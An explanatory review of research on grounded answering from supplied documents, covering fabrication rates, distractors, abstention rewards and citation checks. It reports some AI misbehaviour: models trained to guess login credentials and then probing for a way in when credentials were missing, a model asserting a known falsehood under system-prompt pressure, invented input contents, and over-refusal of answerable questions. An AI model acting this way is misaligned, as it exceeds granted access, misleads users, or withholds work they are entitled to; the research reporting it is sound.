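Roig uses templates, with no language model, to turn a database of invented facts into documents. Because the contents of the documents are known exactly, a program can mark every answer. Some questions require one fact from one document, and others require counting, adding or comparing across documents. The rest are traps, which ask about an entity that appears in none of the documents or a detail that a particular document leaves out. The fabrication rate is the share of traps that a model gets wrong. It covers facts that a model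 makes up, and the study doesn't measure fabricated citations.

These are the lowest fabrication rates that some of the models achieved at each length, as percentages:

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19 | 3.19 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.35 | 7.36 | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04 | 7.99 | 10.25 |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04 | 13.75 | 69.53 |
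| GLM 4.7 | 16.27 | 10.42 | 46.73 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08 | 38.82 | 43.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50 | 56.67 | Not tested |

GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate of invented answers at any length, 1.19%, but the median model invented an answer to about a quarter of the traps even at 32,000 tokens. Only 11 of the 35 models were tested at 200,000 tokens, and all of them exceeded 10%. GLM 4.5 was not among them, so the result doesn't show that every open-weight model would exceed 10% at that length.

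GLM 4.6 and Qwen3 Next had the same rate at 32,000 tokens, but at 200,000 tokens one model's rate was almost seven times as high as the other's. A developer who tested only short contexts would have had no reason to prefer either.

Roig also found that a model can be good at locating facts and still often invent them. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B answered 91.5% and 90.2% of the single-document questions correctly, but GLM 4.5 Air invented answers to 3.4% of the traps and Llama to 49.5%. Finding a fact only requires a match somewhere in the documents, so a model that always answers could get every ordinary question right and still fail every trap. To recognise a trap, the model has to establish that there is no match anywhere and then say so, even though its training may have favoured giving an answer.

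Resisting fabrication and locating facts are only partly separate abilities. In this study, all seven models with fabrication rates below 10% at 32,000 tokens also located more than 91% of the facts. A low fabrication rate can also mislead on its own. Llama 3.2 1B's rate fell from 47% to 28% between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, but the model answered almost nothing correctly at either length.

Longer contexts especially reduced accuracy on questions that require combining information from several documents. Qwen3 Coder 480B still located 81.7% of single facts at 200,000 tokens, but its accuracy on questions across documents fell from 93.1% to 60.7%. This agrees with CiteControl, where the models differed in how well they answered the same kind of question.

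Roig works for the company Kamiwaza AI and developed the test method himself. None of the 35 models is Kamiwaza's, so the company has no obvious stake in the ranking, but nobody has yet replicated the results with another method. The study left out proprietary models such as GPT-5.2. The rates in the table are optimistic because each is the best result across several temperatures (settings for how randomly a model picks its next token) and types of hardware, and a user would not know the best combination in advance.

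### Is it the length or the distractors?

Longer contexts in Roig's test contain more documents built from the same templates, so they probably also contain more distractors. Other experiments separate the effects of length and distractors.

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the evidence at the start of the input, the question at the end, and unrelated essays in between. With 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, as many as without the essays, but its accuracy on the problems dropped by 24.2%.

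Even blank filler could cause a failure. One problem stated that x1 is 100, that x2 equals x1, and that x3 is x2 + 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, a model computed x2 as 100, then answered that x3 couldn't be found because the value of x2 was missing. In a grounded system this would be a wrong abstention, because the context contained all the evidence needed.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and their results differed greatly. Adding 30,000 spaces lowered GPT-4o's score on the multiple-choice problems by one point and Claude 3.5's by almost 68. Du and colleagues suggest having the model recite the evidence, then answer from a new, short prompt that contains only the recitation and the question. This improved GPT-4o's score on a long-context benchmark by up to 4%. The improvement is another reason to have a model quote its evidence first, as FRONT and GRACE do, although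 with those methods the model still has the long context when it answers.

Newer models seem to cope better with unrelated text. Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, took 270 questions about real reports and papers and surrounded each source document with two or four others. In one version the extra documents were on the same topic but lacked the answer. In the other, they were distractors chosen for different questions, which made them similar in length but usually unrelated. These are the percentages of correct answers:

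| Extra documents | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| Two unrelated | 76.7 | 72.2 | 72.6 |
| Two on the same topic | 73.7 | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| Four unrelated | 74.8 | 71.1 | 70.7 |
| Four on the same topic | 70.7 | 72.6 | 68.2 |

Adding four unrelated documents roughly tripled the length of the input and lowered GPT-5 mini's score by 1.5 points, while adding four documents on the same topic lowered it by 5.6. For this model, the similarity of the extra text mattered more than its amount. The difference between the two kinds of document was statistically significant when Luo and colleagues pooled both sizes (p = 0.016), but it amounts to about ten questions in a single run, and the same-topic documents were slightly longer. Gemini 3.5 Flash's score hardly changed. Every question had an answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether extra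 length makes these models more likely to invent one.

Distractors have much larger effects when they are written to mislead. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a misleading text for each test question. On MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.3% with no distractor, 85.0% with a random document and 37.4% with the misleading text. GPT-OSS 120B fell from 85.0% to 64.3%, and Qwen3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 70.0% to 16.2%.

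A drop of 50 points and a drop of five are compatible because the studies obtained their distractors in different ways. Luo and colleagues searched for real documents on the same topic, which is close to what a search engine supplies. Lee and colleagues wrote text after seeing the question, which is closer to a worst case or to a web page that someone has planted. The studies also used different models, so some of the gap may reflect progress in the models. A developer with an ordinary archive can probably expect a drop nearer the smaller figure, unless the archive contains many near-duplicates, such as successive versions of a contract.

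### Position

Earlier language models often missed evidence in the middle of a long input, an effect researchers call "lost in the middle". Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested whether this effect persists by placing the one useful document at five positions among 20. In English, the gap between a model's best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3 1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Five scores would differ somewhat by chance, so the last two gaps may not reflect position at all. They also report that position barely affects models that reason at length before answering.

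The problem hasn't disappeared in other languages. DeepSeek-V4 had a gap of 6.2 points in Arabic, although GPT-5.2's was only 1.2.

Position effects also depend on how a developer lays out the prompt. Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026), in *Mixing Matters*, tested small, older models with ten documents each. Their main Transformer (the standard architecture for language models) did better when the evidence came first or last than when it was in the middle. Two state-space models, which read the input through a running summary, did better only when it came last. But a different prompt template cut the Transformer's advantage for the beginning from 7.0 points to 0.5, and repeating the question before and after the documents gave a state-space model a 10.3-point advantage it hadn't had before. These exploratory results, from a workshop paper, suggest that developers should test their own prompt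 layout before rearranging documents based on published findings about position.

The effect may be smaller still in a real system. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites work by Cuconasu and colleagues that found position bias to be marginal in practical retrieval. Search results put both the right passage and distracting ones near the top, so favouring a position can help or harm, depending on which kind of passage it holds.

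### Measuring one context

All of these figures are averages over questions. A system that averages 90% might fail 10% of the time on every question, or it might always fail on the same tenth of the questions and never on the rest. In the first case, taking the majority of three answers would raise the average to about 97%, assuming the attempts are independent and the wrong answers agree with each other. In the second case, it would not help, and the developer would need to find and fix the bad contexts.

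To estimate how reliably a model answers from one context, an evaluator fixes the question, the documents and their order, has the model answer n times in separate sessions, and checks each answer. If k answers pass, the estimated pass rate is k/n. The temperature should match the one used in deployment. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token, so repeated answers are nearly identical and the estimate will be close to 0 or 1.

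In an invented example, the model answers the museum question 20 times with the original four documents, and 19 answers pass by giving 2019 and citing [2][4]. The evaluator then adds a document saying that Dorvik's railway museum reopened in 2017, and only 12 of 20 new answers pass. The 95% confidence intervals for the two pass rates are roughly 76–99% and 39–78%. Twenty samples per test are therefore enough to suggest that the new document makes the model less reliable, but too few to measure the size of the drop precisely.

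High reliability takes many more samples to establish. If a model fails on a context 5% of the time, eight sampled answers will still all pass about two times in three. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%, an evaluator needs 59 consecutive passes, and for a rate below 1%, about 300. Taking that many samples is practical for a handful of important contexts, such as a clinic's dosing guideline, but not for a whole archive.

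Taking more samples can't correct a faulty check. If the checker wrongly accepts [4] alone as sufficient evidence, the incomplete citation will pass all 300 times. A pass rate also doesn't carry over to other arrangements of the same documents, so a careful evaluator would shuffle them and repeat the test.

Published benchmarks rarely report how often a model fails when it is asked the same question repeatedly. Luo and colleagues ran each condition once. Roig ran every configuration eight times but reports rates for whole sets of questions. He promises to release the raw outputs, which should allow someone to calculate the failure rate for each question.

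### What pass rates mean for training

GRPO makes no update when all the answers in a group earn the same reward. With a pass-or-fail reward, this happens with probability p^G + (1−p)^G, where p is the context's pass rate and G is the group size. With groups of eight:

| Pass rate | Calculation | Groups that teach nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.5⁸ + 0.5⁸ | 0.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.8⁸ + 0.2⁸ | 16.8% |
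| 0.95 | 0.95⁸ + 0.05⁸ | 66.3% |
| 0.99 | 0.99⁸ + 0.01⁸ | 92.3% |

The formula is symmetrical, so a context the model passes 5% of the time wastes as many groups as one it passes 95% of the time.

An average pass rate is therefore a poor measure of how useful a training set is. Suppose a model passes each context in one set of 100 half the time, while in another set of 100 it always passes 50 and always fails the other 50. Both sets average 50%, but almost every group from the first produces an update and no group from the second does. If the reward only checked citations, RepliQA would be a poor training set for most of the models in CiteControl, because they already get nearly all of its citations right. They would have much more to learn from MuSiQue.

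The obvious response is to sample each context a few times before training and keep those with intermediate pass rates. DAPO does something similar during training by discarding unanimous groups. This selection follows the model as it improves, but DAPO still spends compute generating the answers it discards. Larger groups also help. At a pass rate of 0.95, 44% of groups of 16 would be unanimous, and only 19% of groups of 32, but these sizes require two and four times as many answers per context as groups of 8. Partial credit, such as GRACE's overlap score, is another option.

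Dropping contexts with a high pass rate removes the corrections for rare failures, which a mature product needs most. A context with a 95% pass rate is still useful for training, because when one answer in a group of eight fails, its advantage is about −2.65 and training strongly discourages it.

Filtering out contexts with a pass rate of zero could also delete the examples that should teach a model to decline, because a model that never abstains fails every question whose documents lack the answer. The developer should instead set the proportion of unanswerable questions first, then select by difficulty among answerable and unanswerable questions separately. If the model never abstains even by chance, it will need some supervised examples first. A pass rate of zero can also mean that the reference answer is wrong, so some of these contexts are worth reading by hand.

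The evidence that selection or ordering helps grounded answering is mostly indirect. Bay and Yearick's estimate of how many groups are unanimous comes from mathematics problems. Training in two stages helped Sim and colleagues' models, but the stages differ in the skill they teach rather than in measured difficulty. GRACE did better with its graded distractors than with simple training data. This supports using a range of difficulty but doesn't show that any particular order matters. None of these experiments compared training on contexts sorted by pass rate with training on the same contexts in random order.

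Lee and colleagues tested whether training on contexts with distractors makes a model more robust to them. They averaged Qwen3 4B's scores on 11 tests, including tests of reasoning and tool use as well as questions about documents. With written distractors, the average was 24.6 before training. Supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 16.7. Reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer raised it to 31.5, and adding a reward for identifying the helpful information raised it to 33.4.

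That last step is small, and on MuSiQue the extra reward lowered the score from 22.4 to 20.5. The paper reports a much larger gain with random documents, from 35.7 to 55.5, but it averages scores using the harmonic mean, which is only about 44.7 for the 11 individual scores. Difficult contexts seem useful in training, but the choice of method mattered more here than the extra reward, since the same kind of data made the model worse under supervised fine-tuning and better under reinforcement learning.

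## What should a model do when the documents are insufficient, ambiguous or contradictory?

The documents supplied for the Tarvenia museum question name Dorvik as the capital [2], date the reopening of its museum to 2019 [4], and date the reopening of a museum in Port Halsa to 2011 [1]. A small change to the documents or the question can leave the answer unsettled:

| Situation | Variant of the example | Desired answer |
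|---|---|---|
| The needed document is missing | Delete [2], which names the capital | "The documents do not identify Tarvenia's capital. The city museum in Dorvik reopened in 2019 [4] and the one in Port Halsa in 2011 [1]." |
| The question fits two entities | Ask "When did the city museum in Tarvenia reopen?" | "The one in Dorvik reopened in 2019 [2][4] and the one in Port Halsa in 2011 [1]." |
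| Two documents disagree | Add "[5] The city museum in Dorvik reopened in 2021" | "The documents disagree. One gives 2019 [4] and another gives 2021 [5]." |
| A document disagrees with parametric memory | Suppose Tarvenia is real and the model learned in training that the museum reopened in 2018 | "According to [4], it reopened in 2019", possibly with a warning |

A model should give something like a refusal only when a document is missing, and even then it should report what the supplied documents do contain. Much of the research still considers only whether a model answers or abstains, because that choice is easier to label and reward.

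### The needed document is missing

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines when the documents are enough to answer a question. A context C is sufficient for a question Q if and only if some answer to Q is plausible given the information in C. A plausible answer has to be of the right kind, so a question about a birthplace needs a location.

This is close to the attribution test of Rashkin and colleagues, which checks whether a passage supports a particular answer. Sufficiency requires only that the context support some answer, so a system can check for it before the model writes anything and without knowing the correct answer. A context can therefore be sufficient and wrong. If [4] misprinted the year, the museum question would still have sufficient context.

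A model may combine facts from the context, but it may not supply a missing fact needed to connect them. In one of Joren and colleagues' examples, the birthplace of Bob's mother does not establish where Bob was born. The context becomes sufficient if it also includes the facts that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Deleting [2] likewise makes the context in the museum example insufficient.

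To apply the definition at scale, Joren and colleagues prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro with instructions and one worked example. They tested it on 115 question-context pairs that people had labelled, including many insufficient contexts that mentioned the right names. It labelled 93.0% correctly. Its precision and recall imply that 62 contexts were sufficient and 53 were not, and that it mislabelled four of each. With so few examples, the true accuracy could be from about 87% to 96%.

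They also tried TRUE, the entailment model that ALCE uses to grade citations, and gave it the reference answer to look for. It scored 82.6% and missed 17 of the 62 sufficient contexts. Some misses are expected because a context can support an answer other than the reference, for example when two people share a name.

The classifier labelled the context insufficient for 55.4% of a sample of 500 MuSiQue questions, even though the sample came from the part of MuSiQue that is supposed to be answerable from its 20 supplied passages. Cutting the passages off at 6,000 tokens does not explain this, because raising the limit to 10,000 made almost no difference. Either many of the passages leave out a step that the dataset's creators took for granted, or the classifier struggles with long chains of reasoning. Joren and colleagues don't break down its accuracy by the number of steps, so it is hard to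 say which.

### What models did with insufficient context

Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 2 27B answer questions from three datasets, and sorted the responses into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. When the context was insufficient, the models tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained, especially on questions that took several steps to answer. Claude abstained more than Gemini and GPT-4o but answered fewer questions correctly.

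Supplying documents made the models abstain less often. Claude's abstention rate fell from 84.1% without documents to 52% with them, Gemini's from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Joren and colleagues suggest that the presence of any context raises a model's confidence. Part of the drop is legitimate because some of the documents contained the answer. Wrong answers on insufficient contexts are therefore better evidence of a problem.

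The larger models also gave correct answers to 35–62% of the questions with insufficient context. Joren and colleagues think that parametric memory explains most of this, since the models could answer many of the same questions with no documents. But some correct answers remained after they removed those questions. They found several other explanations:

- **Luck:** A yes-or-no question gives a guess a 50% chance, and a question about which of two bands has more members is not much harder.
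- **A gap that memory can fill:** One context described *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* as a video game and named Walt Disney as the voice of Mickey Mouse. The model had to supply the link between the game and the character.
- **A lucky reading of the question:** One question asked for the spouse of "a cast member" of a film with a large cast, and the model happened to choose the intended one.
- **Grading errors:** The classifier or the judge model was wrong.

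Whether these answers are good depends on what the model is allowed to use. Joren and colleagues let it combine the context with its own knowledge, so they warn against making it abstain whenever the context is insufficient. Under the strict rule that a model must answer only from the supplied documents, all of these answers are failures, except where the grading was wrong.

These models are from 2024. Anthropic has tested newer ones on a cruder kind of gap, where the prompt refers to material that isn't there. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test with two sets of 500 prompts that checks whether the model claims to have tools it lacks or invents the content of missing inputs. Such a prompt might ask the model to summarise an attached contract when none is attached.

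Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, has no such test in its honesty section, but it reports a score for "input hallucination", meaning that the model invents or seriously misrepresents the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier messages. Other Claude models probed each model in about 4,100 simulated sessions, and Claude Mythos 5 graded the results. Mythos 5.1 hallucinated inputs significantly less than earlier Claude models.

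That is encouraging, but it compares models rather than measuring an error rate. The absolute values mean little because the audit scores every session for input hallucination, including the many that give the model no particular reason to invent a document. The grader is also a Claude model, and Anthropic lists the realism of the scenarios among the audit's weaknesses.

### When is a guess worth making?

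Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −c for a wrong answer. If a model has a probability p of being right, an attempt earns on average

p − (1 − p)c

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only if p > c/(1 + c).

With [2] deleted, the model has the reopening dates of two museums and no way to tell which city is the capital. If the two are equally likely, a guess has a 50% chance:

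| Penalty c | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Average score for a 50% guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | −1.5 |
| 9 | 90% | −4.0 |

The top row shows ordinary grading, which reports the percentage of correct answers. It gives a wrong answer the same score as an honest statement that the documents don't contain the answer, so the best strategy is always to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) connects invented answers with this incentive. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites that paper for the point that reinforcement learning can also encourage guessing, and adds that guessing leaves the user to find the mistakes.

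Anthropic's system card describes some training tasks that required the model to use a computer showing a login screen, but the prompt did not supply suitable credentials. Training rewarded attempts that got past the screen, for instance by guessing a common username and password. Anthropic then built a separate test in which the credentials were also missing, and all the production Claude models it tried looked for a way in on every task. A better response would have been to report that the credentials were missing. Anthropic has since withdrawn about half of its computer-use training environments until it can improve them, because they rewarded cheating or left room for it.

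The penalty for wrong answers affects which model scores higher. On AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that models answer from memory, Anthropic subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, so c = 1. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score, 0.57, was slightly lower but within the margin of error, so the additional correct and incorrect answers must have roughly cancelled out. Mythos 5.1 would therefore rank higher on accuracy alone but clearly lower with c = 4.

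When a model must answer only from supplied documents, p has to be the probability that the answer is both correct and supported by those documents. If p measured correctness alone and Tarvenia were a real country, a model could be 99% sure of its capital from training, and under the formula it would answer even with [2] deleted. The grader must therefore treat an unsupported answer as wrong even when it is true, as the refusal rewards in Ground-GRPO and GRACE do in different ways.

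### Training a model to give up

This scoring can also be used as a training reward. Arora and colleagues give 1 for success, 0 for an error, and an amount between 0 and 1 for a fallback, such as abstaining. These rewards create the same incentive as the scores +1, 0 and −c, because adding c to each score and dividing by 1 + c gives 1, c/(1 + c) and 0. The fallback reward, which the formulas below call t, is therefore the confidence threshold. GRPO standardises rewards within each group, so it would compute identical advantages from either version.

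In practice this reward often fails. Arora and colleagues trained a small network to cross a maze, with an easily reached safe square as the fallback. After a few training steps with t = 0.4, the network went to the safe square every time, whether it was trained with GRPO or RLOO (a close relative). With RLOO, every value of t from 0.3 upwards had this result. At 0.1 the network stopped using the safe square, and at 0.2 it learned a little but soon stopped improving. They also trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics, using RLOO and t = 0.4, and it ended up abstaining on every training problem.

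This happens mostly because a model may solve only 5% of the problems it attempts early in training, so on almost every problem it can expect to score more by abstaining for 0.4 points than by trying. Training therefore makes abstention more common, and the model then makes too few attempts to learn how to solve anything. Arora and colleagues also prove that the expected update shrinks towards zero as any one outcome approaches certainty, so further training does little to change a model that almost always abstains.

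Their method, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity:

(1 − t) log P(success) + t log(1 − P(error))

The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so a model that hardly ever succeeds can gain a lot by succeeding slightly more often. In a group of sampled answers, each correct answer receives

(1 − t)/(number correct) + t/(number correct or abstaining)

Each abstention receives only the term with t, and each error receives 0. GracefulRL then subtracts the group's mean. (It also adds a small smoothing constant to the denominators, which this example leaves out.)

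Suppose the museum question has all its documents and the model answers eight times. One answer is correct, two are abstentions and five are wrong. With t = 0.4, the answers score as follows after subtracting the mean:

| Answer | Ordinary reward | GracefulRL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.775 | +0.608 |
| Abstention | +0.175 | +0.008 |
| Wrong | −0.225 | −0.125 |

When the model can sometimes answer a question, the ordinary reward still encourages abstaining, whereas GracefulRL puts nearly all of the encouragement on the correct answer. If the group contained only two abstentions and six errors, each abstention would score +0.15 under GracefulRL. GracefulRL therefore trains the model to abstain mainly on questions it cannot answer.

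Like GRPO, GracefulRL learns nothing from a group of answers that all fail in the same way. Mendi and Bent (2026) had this problem in *Why2Speak* when they used GRPO to train Qwen3 8B to decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent in a group conversation. With two different rewards, the trained model scored 0.520 and 0.549 on macro-F1, indistinguishable from the untrained model's 0.536. Arora and colleagues found that larger groups improved GracefulRL most when t was high.

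### Results on abstention

Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on mathematics problems with five values of t and a different instruction for each. They instructed the model to be optimistic and always attempt an answer at t = 0, and to be careful and avoid guessing at t = 0.8. A single model therefore learned several levels of caution, and a developer could choose one in the prompt.

On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the cautious instruction cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by 3.1 points. If the optimistic version never abstained, it solved 20.9% of the problems and the cautious version solved 17.8%. An ordinary accuracy leaderboard would rank the optimistic version higher, although it gave almost nine times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of c = 1 for each wrong answer, the optimistic version would score −58.2 and the cautious version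 +8.9.

The cautious version was still overconfident. A model that answers only when it has more than an 80% chance of being right should get more than 80% of its answers right. On AIME, this one got at most about two in three right (17.8 right for every 8.9 wrong). AIME is harder than many of the problems in the test suite, so the model may judge its chances better elsewhere, but setting t does not guarantee the corresponding accuracy.

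None of this training involved documents. The closest evidence is from AbstentionBench, a collection of unanswerable and underspecified questions on subjects such as history, geography and medicine. The model's F1 for abstaining rose from 0.472 with t = 0.2 to 0.677 with t = 0.8. An ordinary instruction-tuned version of Qwen3 4B scored 0.590. So some of the caution the model learned from mathematics carried over to other subjects.

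To work with supplied documents, the method would also need training data that marks which questions the documents can answer. Arora and colleagues count it as an advantage that nobody has to label which problems are too hard, because the model's failures identify them. But if a model answers the museum question from memory, its answer matches the reference and isn't counted as a failure.

Supervised fine-tuning has worked less well. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 3 on examples in which "I don't know" replaced some of the answers. The models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained, and when they abstained more, they sometimes gave fewer correct answers.

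### The cost of refusing too often

A model that refuses answerable questions isn't much use. Models trained with Trust-Align, for example, answered fewer than half of the specialist questions they could have answered. Measures of unsupported claims don't detect over-refusal, because a refusal can't contain a false statement.

The share of refusals that are mistaken depends on how many questions the documents can answer. Suppose a help desk receives 1,000 questions, its manuals answer 900 of them, and it refuses whenever the classifier of Joren and colleagues labels the context insufficient. If the classifier makes mistakes at the same rates as on their 115 examples, the help desk will correctly refuse about 92 questions and wrongly refuse about 58. Nearly four in ten refusals would be mistakes, even though the classifier is 93% accurate. Their test set was deliberately hard, so an ordinary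 manual would probably cause fewer errors, but when the documents usually contain the answer, even a low error rate on answerable questions can account for a large share of refusals.

Joren and colleagues recommend combining the classifier with a second signal, the model's own estimate of whether its answer is correct. A simple statistical model (logistic regression) uses both signals to predict the risk of an error, and the system abstains when that risk exceeds a threshold. The developer can change the threshold without retraining the language model, for example to make a medical product abstain more often.

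When the same share of questions was answered, combining the sufficiency label with the model's confidence usually gave more accurate answers than using confidence alone. On HotpotQA, the label improved accuracy by more than 10% for Gemma 2 27B at the strictest thresholds, and by more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when the system answered about 70% of the questions. On MuSiQue, where Gemma answered only 18.4% of the questions correctly, the label did not improve accuracy. Joren and colleagues produced the label with a smaller classifier that reads the context in chunks of 1,600 tokens and accepts it if any one chunk is sufficient. If [2] and [4] fell into different chunks, such a classifier could reject a context that contains the whole answer.

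Training data can also make a model too cautious. Mendi and Bent found that one form of fine-tuning made their model worse only when the examples called for speaking more often than real conversations did. The model could still tell when to speak about as well as before, but it had learned the wrong overall rate of speaking. A model trained on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions may likewise refuse too often in a product where most questions have an answer. This is only an analogy, since their data had no documents. A developer can check for excessive refusals by testing the model on a realistic mix of questions.

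Caution can increase success. When Arora and colleagues trained a language model to play Minesweeper, where uncovering a mine ends the game, a fallback reward of 0.5 raised the share of games won from 67.4% to 77.4% and lowered the share that hit a mine from 17.0% to 6.0%. They suggest that playing safely left the model in better positions later in the game. Caution may not bring a similar benefit when a model answers a question in one go.

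A partial answer often avoids the choice. With [2] deleted, the model can reply, "The documents do not identify the capital, but the museum in Dorvik reopened in 2019 [4]." The documents support everything in this reply, and a reader who knows the capital has the answer. Rewards tend to discourage such replies. Ground-GRPO, for example, recognises a refusal by its similarity to a standard sentence, so it would probably treat this reply as an attempt to answer.

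### The question fits two entities

The original documents contain two good answers to the question "When did the city museum in Tarvenia reopen?" Joren and colleagues would probably call this context sufficient. In their example, the question is what sport Mia plays, and the context mentions a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. They count this context as sufficient because it contains the answer whichever Mia the user means.

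Other details in the documents can resolve an ambiguity. Suppose the question is what country Ali lives in, and the documents say he lives in Paris. This context is insufficient, because there is a Paris in Texas as well as in France. It becomes sufficient if the documents add that he took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, since no train runs to Marseille from Texas. A careful model should look for such details before it reports an ambiguity.

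A label of "sufficient" therefore doesn't determine how a model should reply. A model could judge that the documents cover the museum question, pick Port Halsa, and answer "2011 [1]". The documents would fully support that answer, but half of the people asking would get the wrong date. This is close to the wrong-entity error that Caruzzo and colleagues measured in clinical answers, except that here the user's question fits both entities.

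Giving both answers with their cities is better, and adds only a few words. With 20 museums, it would be better to ask which one the user means. The choice also depends on how the answer will be used. A person can pick the relevant date from a list, but a program that expects a single year can't, so in that case the model should ask or abstain.

Grading can undo this. If the reference answer is only "2019", an exact-match check fails a reply that gives both dates and passes a lucky guess, as happened with the question about the cast member's spouse. ASQA, the set of ambiguous questions in ALCE, works better because it lists several reference answers, so a reply that covers more than one reading scores higher.

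A question may also fit no entity because it contains a false assumption, such as "When did the museum in Tarvenia's capital, Port Halsa, reopen?" Document [1] appears to answer it, but [2] shows that the assumption is wrong. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that, on a test Anthropic had recently made harder, Claude Mythos Preview handled false premises honestly, rather than going along with them, 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

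### Two documents disagree

Suppose [5] gives 2021 as the year the museum in Dorvik reopened. Joren and colleagues' formal definition requires only that a plausible answer exists, and the documents now give two. But they also state that contradictory information can make a context insufficient, and that a context with several plausible answers must provide some way to distinguish the questions that would lead to each. The context here is insufficient because both dates are about the same museum, so no more precise question would separate them.

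If contradictory documents count as insufficient context, a system that abstains whenever context is insufficient would tell the reader that the documents don't contain the answer. This is misleading when they contain two conflicting answers, and the disagreement may be the most useful information in them. For example, someone comparing two versions of a contract would want to know that the notice period is 30 days in one and 60 in the other.

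Sometimes the documents show which one to believe. If [4] is the museum's annual report for 2019 and [5] is a newspaper article from 2017 about the planned reopening, the model should prefer [4] and say why. Counting how many documents agree is less reliable, because three websites that give 2021 may have copied it from one another and would then be only one piece of evidence.

Citation scores barely reflect whether an answer mentions contradictions between documents. ALCE checks a statement only against the documents cited for it. An answer of "2019 [2][4]" gets full marks for recall and precision even when [5] contradicts it, and so does "2021 [2][5]". A reward based on those scores would give a model no reason to mention the disagreement. Developers who want the model to mention it have to reward that separately, for instance by adding contradictory documents to some training questions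 and requiring both dates with the right citation for each. This check is easy to write because the developers know which document gives which date.

### A document disagrees with the model's memory

Now suppose that Tarvenia is real and the model learned in training that the museum reopened in 2018. Document [4] gives 2019, and no other document mentions the date. Under Joren and colleagues' definition, the context is sufficient because it contains a plausible answer, which need not be true.

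Models don't handle such conflicts consistently, as Sun and colleagues found, and researchers disagree about what a model should do.

One view is that the model should report what the document states, as the strict rule requires. If a lease says 2019 and the model changes it to 2018 without saying so, readers can't check the answer, because no supplied document contains 2018. What the model remembers about other leases is also not evidence that this one contains a mistake.

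The opposing view is that a model shouldn't repeat a statement when it has good reason to think it false. Search results include errors, jokes and pages planted to mislead, and repeating a passage like the one recommending motor oil for a toothache could hurt someone. The training method in *Resisting Contextual Interference* follows this view.

Anthropic's honesty tests show why a developer might worry about training a model to defer too much. One test, MASK, measures how often a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Mythos 5.1 did worse on it than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview, which Anthropic treats as a regression. For example, it was more willing to write that the moon landing was faked when a system prompt pushed it to. In its written reasoning, it identified the claim as false but complied because it considered the response low-harm.

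Attributing claims to their sources resolves much of the disagreement. If document [4] wrongly says that the museum reopened in 2019, a model can still truthfully write "According to [4], the museum reopened in 2019." Rashkin and colleagues' test of whether a source supports a claim has the same form. Attribution lets the model keep to its documents without vouching for them, unlike asserting a conspiracy theory because a prompt asked for it.

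Attribution alone isn't enough when a reader might act on the claim. Adding "according to [3]" to bad advice about a toothache is unlikely to protect someone who has one. The model should also add a warning and say that it comes from outside the documents. This slightly breaks the rule of answering only from the documents, so the developer should explicitly allow it.

The reasoning behind the abstention threshold can also help decide when a model should warn that a document may be wrong. Suppose an unnecessary warning does 1 unit of harm and an uncorrected falsehood does k units. If the document has a probability q of being wrong, a warning is worthwhile when qk > 1 − q, which means q > 1/(1 + k). For a museum's opening date, k might be 1, so the model should warn only if the document is more likely wrong than right. For medical advice, k might be 99, so the model should warn if the chance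 of error is above 1%. These values of k are invented, and a model's estimate of q may be poor, particularly for events after its training ended. But the formula explains why a developer could reasonably want a model to warn about a possible error in medical advice but not in an opening date.

Silently replacing the document's answer with a remembered one is the hardest policy to defend under either view. If the model answers "2018 [4]" but document 4 gives a different year, a reader who checks can't tell whether the model misread the document or deliberately replaced its answer.

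## Can system design rule out invented identifiers?

Software can guarantee that a model cites only supplied documents. The developer knows the valid identifiers before the model starts writing, so a program can check every citation against them or stop the model from writing any others. For the Tarvenia museum question, this excludes [7], because the context has only four documents. It doesn't exclude "2011 [1]", which cites a real document about a museum in the wrong city, or "2018 [4]", although document 4 gives 2019.

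### Short numbers and database keys

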